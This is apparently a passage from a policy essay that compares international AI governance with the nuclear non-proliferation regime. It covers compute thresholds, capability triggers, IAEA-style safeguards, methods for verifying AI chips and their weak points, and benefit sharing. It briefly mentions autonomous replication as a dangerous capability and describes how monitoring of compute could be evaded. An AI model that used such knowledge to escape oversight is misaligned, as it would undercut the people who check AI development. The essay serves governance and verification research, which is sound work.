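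Horowitz and Kahn would rather put the effort into standards bodies like those for civil aviation and telecommunications. They think that export controls provide time, and that what matters is how it is used. Helen Toner makes a similar argument about the threat from terrorists and criminals in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She wants governments to make the most of "adaptation buffers", the interval before a new capability becomes widely available. Sastry and colleagues, who favour chip controls much more strongly, also recommend using large, governable computing systems to build defences against what people will later do with small ones. The length of the interval depends on how fast developers learn to achieve the same capabilities with less computing power.

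### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Kamel observes that a significant quantity of computing power "will always be a moving target". If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* / *r*ᵗ after *t* years, and the requirement will halve every 12 × ln 2 / ln *r* months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a widely cited estimate of about 3 for *r*, which gives a halving time of 7.6 months. On that estimate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will need a ninth as much in two years. But 3 is now the lowest of the published estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026), which go up to 60. The table shows the results after two years for *r* values of 3, 60 and an arbitrary 10 in between. The last column gives the number of H100 chips that would complete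 the run in ninety days at 30 per cent of full speed.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Halving time | Needed after two years | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10²⁶ FLOP | 43,000 |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,800 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 10²⁴ FLOP | 430 |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 12 |

A smuggler, or a small company unaware of the treaty, could easily acquire twelve chips. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP goes out of date within two years at the slow rate but can still be revised, while at the fast rate it is close to useless.

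The estimates vary so much partly because this progress is hard to measure. As a check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier one's capability with less computation. But some improvements help only in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes. One was the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If most gains depend on scale, someone with twelve chips would not get all of them, and the bottom row of the table is too pessimistic.

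A cap on computing power would not necessarily stop algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation it took to develop each. Half of them would have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips. Good ideas seem to take little computation to find, even if some need much more to show their full benefit. Automated research could also speed up progress beyond any past estimate.

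Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. This keeps the rule accurate but can widen its reach. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP affects a few very large companies. If regulators have to lower it to 10²⁴ and then to 10²², they will supervise universities and start-ups too, and each reduction will weaken the argument that the rule leaves ordinary computing alone. *The Closing Window* describes the end point, at which one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and control through computing power would probably be infeasible.

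This matters more if the treaty is meant to keep a fixed capability, such as designing a virus, from spreading, because more people can acquire it every year. It matters less if the treaty is meant to stop one state from getting far ahead of the rest, because the most advanced models take more and more computation to train. Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models to remain in a few hands for as long as larger training runs give better results.

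The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the interval that Toner and others want to use. A developer with *n* times less computing power than the leader can match the leader's present model after ln *n* / ln *r* years. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about two years if *r* is 3, and about seven months if *r* is 60. The calculation leaves out stolen weights and imitation of the leader's outputs, both of which would shorten the wait. An agreement that relied on chips alone would therefore need to keep its members willing to cooperate, because what it withholds loses value within months or a few years.

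### No weapons grade for AI

Even an up-to-date threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because these might help someone design a biological weapon. That exception rests on a judgement about one kind of misuse, and controls on uranium need no such exceptions.

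The underlying reason, according to Klyman and Piliero, is that a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and no separate "mode" distinguishes the two. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz and a co-author, lists this as the first obstacle to a grand bargain for AI, because without an equivalent of weapons-grade material, it is hard to say which uses a country would be giving up in return for the benefits. Researchers also lack reliable tests of whether an advanced model is safe. Hatz and her co-author worry too that restricting chips could deepen the division between rival blocs and provoke the race it was meant to prevent.

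Some proposals draw the line at what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky describes the method in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer or government promises in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. The promise might be, for example, that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon will not be released until its weights are secure against theft. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a similar step and lists autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, as a capability that could trigger a response.

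Under such an agreement, countries could keep developing AI until a test set off one of the triggers. The NPT offered its members technology from abroad, whereas this agreement would offer them freedom to continue, and they would give up only capabilities they had agreed to call dangerous. Gains in efficiency would not weaken the rule, because a model that can design a virus would set off a trigger whether it took 10²⁶ or 10²² operations to train. The same rule could apply to American and Chinese companies, without a list of trusted buyers.

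A model's capabilities are harder to measure than an enrichment level, which is a physical property of a sample. A test of a model shows only what the testers managed to get it to do, and someone else might get more out of it with better instructions, extra tools or some cheap further training, as happened with Llama 2 Chat. Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen the weights. Governments turned to computing power as a proxy for these reasons. It is a crude measure, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

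Computing thresholds and model tests work better together. Regulators can use a threshold to identify which training runs deserve attention, then use tests during and after the run to decide what the developer may do next. A biological model trained with little compute would still fall below the threshold, so some kinds of training data would need separate rules.

However, capability triggers do not replace chips as a source of leverage. A government that ignores a trigger loses nothing by keeping its model unless other countries can withhold something in response. Chips are still the most practical thing to withhold, so an agreement based on tested capability would be easiest to enforce while only a few companies can make the chips.

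## Checking that the promise is kept

If an agreement withholds chips from countries that break its rules, someone has to find out which countries break them. Under the NPT, the IAEA does this. Its inspectors check whether all the nuclear material a state has declared is still there, and whether the state has any it did not declare. The agency has done the first check since the treaty began, but it took up the second in earnest only after Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret. An AI agreement would need both checks, and the second would again be harder.

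### From the declaration to the Security Council

Each non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty signs a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the IAEA, based on a common template. The state then declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, except for uranium mines, mills and some waste sites. It also gives the agency design information for each facility, starting as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors compare the finished building with the plans and choose where to take measurements.

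Plant operators keep accounts of the material, and the state passes them on. For each area of a plant, the operators compare the amount that the books predict with the amount they find when they take stock:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

An area that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30 should end with 110. If the operators find 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. No measurement is exact, so small gaps are normal in plants that handle powders and liquids, and inspectors need to know how large a gap should worry them.

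The IAEA's measure for this is the significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that critics think a bomb might take only a half to an eighth as much.

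Inspectors also have to notice in time that material is missing. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming the state has everything else ready. The agency then sets a *timeliness goal*, the period within which inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
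| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

In the first row, the goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state that took metal could in theory finish the parts before the next inspection was due.

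Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not prevent them from doing so. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nobody entering the store, inspectors can rely on their last count instead of repeating it.

During an inspection, inspectors count items, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They do not need to measure everything. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, each containing a kilogram of plutonium. To remove a significant quantity, a state would have to empty at least eight. If inspectors test 250 cans at random, the chance that they miss all eight is about 0.75⁸, or 10 per cent. That gives the 90 per cent chance of detection the IAEA aims for with the most sensitive material.

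When the figures do not add up, the agency asks the state to explain. An unexplained gap of a significant quantity, a broken seal or a refusal to let inspectors in may count as an *anomaly*. Each year the IAEA publishes conclusions of varying strength about every state it inspects. For India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, it concluded only that the particular items under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For the five nuclear-weapon states, it concluded that material in selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it, as their agreements allow.

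If a state appears to be breaking its agreement, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Thirteen of the board's 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the rest (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The agency itself can do little more than suspend its assistance and ask for supplies back. It can report a state whose compliance it cannot verify, without having to prove that the state is making a bomb. Baker finds that in practice it seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

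### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Safeguards have worked well on the material they cover. As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such agreements, and safeguards did not reveal them in time.

Iraq's programme was the most alarming. Part of it was in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting, and the world learned how advanced it was only after an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA missed it partly because its agreements dealt with declared facilities. Baker collects several explanations for why the negotiators accepted this limit. They expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They thought that most states could not build a complete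 fuel industry by themselves, and that no government would let foreign inspectors go wherever they liked. The agency also had no good way to search for secret plants. The experts who offer these explanations give little evidence for them, but the explanations are plausible, and the reliance on intelligence agencies clearly failed in Iraq.

The IAEA began by using powers it already had, such as asking for building designs earlier and wiping surfaces for particles of nuclear material. In 1993 it started a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the *Model Additional Protocol* of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol also declares its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuges and similar equipment, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice. They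 can also take samples anywhere else in the country, with some conditions.

When a state has both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. The conclusion takes time to reach, and in 2021 the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements.

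The protocol is voluntary, and when Baker wrote, many states had not accepted it. Inspectors still depend on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. Baker knows of no state that built a secret plant for making bomb material while under a protocol, but apart from Iran, hardly any state has tried to get the bomb under one. The record is good so far, but too short to show that the protocol would catch a determined government.

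### A significant quantity of chips

To apply the same method to AI, inspectors would first need to know how many missing chips should worry them. Suppose an agreement bans unapproved training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and works at 40 per cent of that speed for ninety days (7.776 million seconds), contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The number of chips needed is therefore

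10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

At 30 per cent of full speed, the rate used in the previous section's estimates, the number of chips would be about 43,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, so 32,000 is about one in every 630. It also equates 10,000 H100 chips with about 10 megawatts of power, so a cluster of 32,000 would draw about 32 megawatts.

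Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb however long a state takes to build it, but the number of chips needed for a run depends on the time available. About 8,000 chips could complete the same run in a year, and 320,000 could do it in nine days. An AI agency would therefore have to account for chip-days, about 2.9 million in this example. Monthly visits might be enough for a cluster of 32,000 chips, but a much larger data centre could finish a run between visits and would need continuous monitoring. The IAEA has a milder form of this problem, since critics say modern centrifuges work too fast for its inspection intervals.

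Counting chips is in one way easier than measuring plutonium, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so the accounts should balance exactly. The number of missing chips that would matter is also large. If 32,000 of a country's million registered chips are missing, inspectors who ask to see 72 chosen at random have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If the threshold falls to 10²⁴ FLOP, 320 missing chips matter, and inspectors need a sample of about 7,200 for the same chance, still less than 1 per cent of the total.

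This calculation covers only registered chips and only one way of getting a dangerous model, which is to train it. A government that copies a finished model's weights needs no training run, and no account shows a loss because the original stays in place. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, the level at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stolen weights are also ready to use, whereas inspectors have days or months before stolen plutonium can be made into a bomb.

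The count also leaves out capability added after a model's main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several ways to add it, including training an existing model further on specialist material, using a larger model to teach a smaller one, and letting a model do more computation before it answers. Inspectors can watch for further enrichment of reactor fuel because it takes centrifuges, but the machines that improve a model may be the same ones that serve its customers.

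The figure of 32,000 will also change. Because of Kamel's "moving target", an AI agency would have to keep revising its significant quantity, whereas the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries.

### Finding and counting the chips

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a scale from deployable to speculative. The table draws on those ratings and on the other assessments in this section. Its middle column lists methods that need engineering but no new science.

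| Nuclear step | In use for AI | Near-term | Research or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Reports by some data centres and developers | International chip registry | – |
| Accounting | Cloud companies' billing records | Recognising training runs despite attempts to mislead | Tamper-resistant meters inside chips |
| Seals and cameras | Power meters, video inspection | Location checks | Network taps and sensors that verify a chip's work |
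| Inspection | Visits to data centres | Outside auditors with wider access | Audits that reliably detect deception by a state |
| Laboratory analysis | – | Attestation for single chips | Attestation for whole clusters, proof of training |
| Tips | Intelligence, whistleblowers | Interviews by inspectors | – |
| Conclusion and referral | – | – | An international AI agency |

No international registry of AI chips exists yet. The closest thing to one is an American rule that requires certain approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that other importers have no such duty. American export records show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, but not how many are still there. They are like nuclear material accounts that list receipts but are never checked against a physical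 inventory.

A registry of new chips would be fairly easy to set up because so few factories make them. Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI used building permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, and it traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. It looked only for large sites, and inspectors with declarations and intelligence would find more. Still, the 4.5 million chips it could not trace to a company amount to about 140 significant quantities on the calculation above. Many belong to smaller companies that probably have nothing to hide, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

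Developers' declarations are also currently unverified. The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the former American reporting rule used a similar threshold. Ansari points out that in both cases the government relies on the developer's figures and has no independent way to check them.

Once a chip is in the register, its owner has to show that it has not moved. In a *delay-based location check*, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has the secure hardware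 that the check requires. Avellar and Grunewald think such checks could start within about a year. The checks cannot locate a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because a chip has to be switched on to reply.

On-site inspection is the most mature method. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high but think it costs too much for routine use. The American agency that enforces export controls is short of money and modern equipment, and they doubt the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would solve this. For comparison, the IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Avellar and Grunewald propose running remote checks continuously and sending inspectors where something looks wrong. They also suggest asking an owner at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip, which would need no new technology.

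Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included a staged inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should confirm the identity of the people they meet and test that the equipment works.

### Finding out what the chips did

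A laboratory can tell from a speck of dust that someone has enriched uranium in a building. But a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one used to answer customers' questions, so the evidence has to come from records made while the chip is running.

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. In one set of tests, software used this kind of data to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has shown that the method would work if an operator did not cooperate.

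*Workload attestation* would give inspectors firmer evidence. The chip produces a signed statement about the program it ran, without revealing the model or the data. The H100 offers a version of this for cloud customers who want proof that their data are safe. But the protection covered one chip at a time, while frontier training runs use thousands together, and Ansari considers the method unready for a treaty.

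*Proof of training* works more like an audit. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector picks an interval, repeats that part of the training on a computer that both sides trust, and checks that it leads to the next saved copy. Researchers have proposed ways to do this but have not yet shown that any is both secure and efficient. A meter inside the chip to count its operations could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread through the world's data centres. If training efficiency improved threefold every year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall more than 6,000-fold over those eight years.

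*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to detect a violation by itself. The first uses security features inside the chips. The next two use devices outside them: taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Some versions could be fitted to existing chips, and both governments could examine the devices before trusting them. The last three layers rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the first three will probably be possible to circumvent until much more research is done, while the last three need relatively little preparation.

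*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that giving inspectors physical access to data centres can often replace technical methods that are not yet feasible. The superpowers did something similar at three missile factories. Each side sent 30 monitors to live near the other's plant and check anything leaving it that was large enough to contain a banned missile. A resident auditor in a data centre would have a harder job, since someone could send a model out over a network cable.

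So far, outside auditors examine AI companies under voluntary arrangements, such as the one the White House Accord of September 2026 calls for. An auditor hired by an American company under an American scheme may reassure Washington but is unlikely to reassure Beijing. Ansari describes a proposed four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice visits and tests designed to catch active deception, and is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", according to the proposal.

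Whistleblowers have a better record of exposing violations than most of the verification technology. Wasil and colleagues recount how defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. A large training run needs many skilled people, any of whom might talk. How much this helps depends on how many of them know what the run is for, how loyal they are and what their government would do to them if they talked.

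### Can AI be made as easy to check as uranium?

In a 2023 study, Baker examines the main reasons governments resisted nuclear inspection, which were secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent. Baker is cautiously optimistic, and argues that with preparation each problem would be no worse for AI than one governments have already accepted.

On secrecy, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their design. Baker's rough estimates put the cost of inspecting AI data centres at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards. An AI agency could start as modestly as the IAEA, which began with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities, and only later searched for undeclared ones.

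The argument has two conditions. Researchers must develop ways to check chips at an acceptable price without exposing the owner's secrets, and governments must set up an initial system that they can strengthen quickly when the political will arises. The argument also covers only training that uses thousands of specialised chips. The first condition has not been met. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature, and Baker reaches much the same conclusion about the technical layers in later work with colleagues.

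Koopmanschap and Barten raise a more basic doubt about whether inspectors could find hidden chips if a violation needed far fewer of them. They divide verification into supervising known chips, keeping new chips inside the system and finding old ones outside it. They expect the first two to remain possible with smaller numbers, because inspectors can deal with each chip individually. The third gets harder as the number falls. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, and the cluster of 32,000 chips would draw three times that much. At a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the agency would be looking for 320 chips drawing about a third of a megawatt.

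A similar problem affects rules that let countries run existing models but not train new ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so checks on how chips are used would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster.

Baker's comparison therefore holds up best for very large training runs over the next few years. Hidden chips lose value as better ones appear, so a complete registry of new chips would gradually make the old stock less important. But over the same period, fewer chips will be needed for a dangerous model, and it is unclear which change will happen faster. The Additional Protocol eased the equivalent nuclear problem partly through environmental samples, which have no counterpart in AI, so an AI agency would have to rely even more on intelligence and whistleblowers.

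An AI agency would also have to inspect different countries. The NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement that restrained the leading AI countries would need them most in the United States and China. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are the closer precedent. Their inspections had no known major failures, but they depended on both governments continuing to allow them. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. If an AI agency found that the United States or China had broken the rules and referred the case to the Security Council, the accused government could veto any action.

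## Access to peaceful benefits

Few governments would welcome foreign inspectors without getting something in return. Article IV of the NPT offers them cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the AI proposals that offer chips or models to other countries copy that promise. Sponsors of these proposals would first want to know how much the nuclear benefit was worth to the countries that received it, and whether it brought some of them closer to building nuclear weapons.

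### What members have received

Article IV created no fund and no timetable, so most of the exchange has happened through trade. Two governments sign a cooperation agreement, and companies in one country then sell reactors, fuel or training to the other. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, counted more than 2,000 such agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. But Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reports that by 2003 more than twenty countries had signed agreements on nuclear power without starting to build a power reactor.

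When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes. Two of them, India and Pakistan, have not joined the NPT, so fewer than one in six NPT members had the benefit people usually associate with the treaty. Buyers also depend on a few sellers. American, Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean companies build most of the world's reactors. The most common type, the light-water reactor, uses enriched uranium, and only twelve countries made fuel rods for it. Russia has long taken back the spent fuel from reactors it supplies, so customers have less reason to separate plutonium and less spent fuel to separate it from.

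Poorer members mostly know Article IV through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which sends equipment, experts and training. Its projects help hospitals treat cancer with radiation and plant breeders develop hardier crops, and they control insect pests by releasing sterilised males. Ford (2018), in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, described the programme to an IAEA conference in Vienna as a benefit of the non-proliferation regime for the developing world. Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, mentions this work on food and public health, but adds that people associate the agency mainly with stopping the spread of weapons.

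The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is small. It depends mainly on a voluntary fund, for which the agency's members set a target of roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s. Spread over about 150 countries, that is some €600,000 each, while a large reactor costs several billion. Countries can also benefit without joining the NPT, as Pakistan does through its membership of the agency. The aid gives health and farm ministries a stake in the IAEA, but it can't have persuaded many states capable of building a bomb to forgo one.

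### Enrichment and the Indian test

Enrichment and reprocessing are the most valuable technologies under Article IV and the most disputed. The article mentions neither, and West Germany and Japan read it as allowing both under inspection. On that reading, as Robichaud points out in Asterisk, a state can keep all its promises and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

India, although outside the treaty, showed how peaceful nuclear assistance could help a country make a nuclear explosive. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. It then separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel in its own plant and used it in a nuclear explosion in May 1974. The Indian government called the explosion peaceful and argued that it had kept its word.

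The exporters responded by tightening the conditions on nuclear sales. In 1974 they issued a "trigger list" of items that a government should sell only if the IAEA could apply safeguards. The main suppliers also began meeting as the London Club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are voluntary, but members write them into their own export laws. The United States also intervened in particular sales. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan each tried to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology, saying it was for their energy programmes. According to Miller, Washington in every case stopped the sale, at least in part, or got stronger safeguards.

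The suppliers later tightened the conditions for ordinary nuclear trade as well. Article III had required safeguards only on the material an exporter supplied, so a country outside the treaty could buy an inspected reactor and still run a secret one. From 1978 the United States sold only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

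Attempts to stop the spread of enrichment altogether have been less successful. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), they could not agree, and the Obama administration fell back on bilateral deals. Under the strictest of these, the "gold standard", a country that wants American nuclear cooperation publicly renounces enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates accepted such terms in 2009. Miller thinks the United States should stop demanding them, because buyers can go to Russia, which does not require the same promise.

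Governments have also tried to make enrichment unnecessary. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes a series of proposals for fuel assurances, which promise a country fuel from abroad so that it need not make its own. The IAEA now keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their supply for political reasons.

The meaning of Article IV is still unsettled, but suppliers have been much readier to sell reactors and fuel than the plants that make fuel. The customer gets electricity, while the dangerous step, making the fuel, stays elsewhere. An AI bargain would most need to imitate this arrangement.

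### Whether civil aid spreads weapons

Fuhrmann thinks that trade under Article IV has encouraged the spread of nuclear weapons, although he later found with Lupu that the treaty itself restrained its members. In his 2009 study, countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. This held even for aid that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. A guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of Iran, which between 1988 and 1992 secretly practised extracting plutonium from fuel pellets it had irradiated in its US-supplied research reactor in Tehran.

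Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) examines a narrower and more alarming kind of help, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. It consists of enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. Miller lists it among the kinds of aid that studies have linked to proliferation. France, for example, helped Israel build a secret reactor and reprocessing plant in the late 1950s, and China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs in the early 1980s.

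*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation projects since 1972 and found that countries receiving aid related to the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The finding does not apply to aid for cancer clinics or crop breeding.

Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build nuclear weapons, using Yugoslavia as his case. Yugoslavia explored developing nuclear weapons and built fuel-cycle facilities, but it never got a bomb.

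Miller's study is the most direct challenge to the idea that nuclear energy leads to nuclear weapons. He ignored agreements and research reactors, and asked whether a country with a power reactor was more likely to start a weapons programme the following year. His data cover 1954 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. The number of weapons programmes, in the last column of the table, can be calculated from the two columns before it.

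| Country's power reactors | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Countries with working reactors were slightly less likely than others to seek the bomb. If reactors under construction also count, countries with an energy programme were more than twice as likely as others to seek it. But that comparison rests on four cases, and about 1.6 would be expected if these countries had sought the bomb at the same rate as countries without reactors. Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan each had an energy programme before seeking the bomb under at least some definitions and dates.

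Richer and more industrial countries are better able to build both power stations and bombs, so Miller also ran nine regressions, most of which allowed for such differences. In seven of them, energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking the bomb, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. One of the less favourable estimates put the odds 40 per cent higher for countries with an energy programme. That would raise a yearly risk of 0.20 per cent to 0.28 per cent, or a thirty-year risk from about 6 per cent to 8 per cent. In the same model, industrial capacity had a far larger effect, multiplying the odds by seven.

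Having an energy programme did not clearly help countries acquire the bomb either. Four of the nine that sought it alongside an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight that had no such programme. The comparison is sensitive to a single case: if North Korea is counted as having an energy programme, the gap widens to 50 per cent against about 29 per cent.

Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also make it politically harder. One reason he gives is that energy programmes attract attention. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking the bomb, analysts underestimated progress 15 per cent of the time if the country had an energy programme and 52 per cent of the time if it did not. They also overestimated progress much more often when there was an energy programme, so they were more suspicious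 of these countries but not more accurate. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country with an energy programme sought the bomb, compared with 9 per cent for countries without one.

The second reason is dependence. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to decide how to answer American pressure over their weapons work. Most thought they had to give in, because nuclear power would soon supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the Americans controlled the fuel. Sweden planned in the 1940s to get plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its power programme, but it came to rely on American heavy water and then found that reactors running on American enriched uranium were cheaper. Washington kept the price of that uranium low to encourage this choice. Both governments had other reasons to stop, including Taiwan's need for American protection.

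Dependence on foreign nuclear supplies deters a state from building weapons only if suppliers are willing to cut it off. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes. France faced no sanctions, and the United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities.

These studies disagree mostly because they count different things, so all four results can be true. Fuhrmann counts agreements, many of which transfer knowledge and never lead to a power station. Kroenig counts the technology for making bomb material, and Brown and Kaplow's finding concerns work on the fuel cycle. Miller counts reactors. An agreement may teach a country something useful for a bomb without giving it nearly as much to lose as several power stations would.

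Part of the disagreement remains. In later work, Fuhrmann examined nuclear energy agreements separately and still found that countries with them were more likely to seek the bomb. Miller replies that many of those countries never built a reactor, but the agreements may still have affected those that did. A government that already wants a bomb may also seek civil aid, in which case the aid did not cause the programme. Measuring aid a year before the programme begins does not fully solve this problem, because governments plan further ahead. With only about fifteen weapons programmes in Miller's data, no statistical method is likely to separate these explanations. The evidence against sharing enrichment and reprocessing technology is much stronger than the evidence against selling reactors and fuel.

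### What an AI bargain could give

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. A sponsor could offer at least six things under these headings.

*Chips* are the most flexible benefit to share, since the recipient can use them to train models, adapt existing ones or run applications. But they are of little use without electricity, data and engineers. Skilled people also tend to leave. By one estimate that Dennis and colleagues cite, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there.

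*Hosted computing* lets a country use chips in somebody else's data centre. The provider can increase, reduce or end the service at any time, and could check usage patterns for signs that a customer is training a dangerous model. Governments might pool machines for this purpose, much as European states pooled money for physics at CERN.

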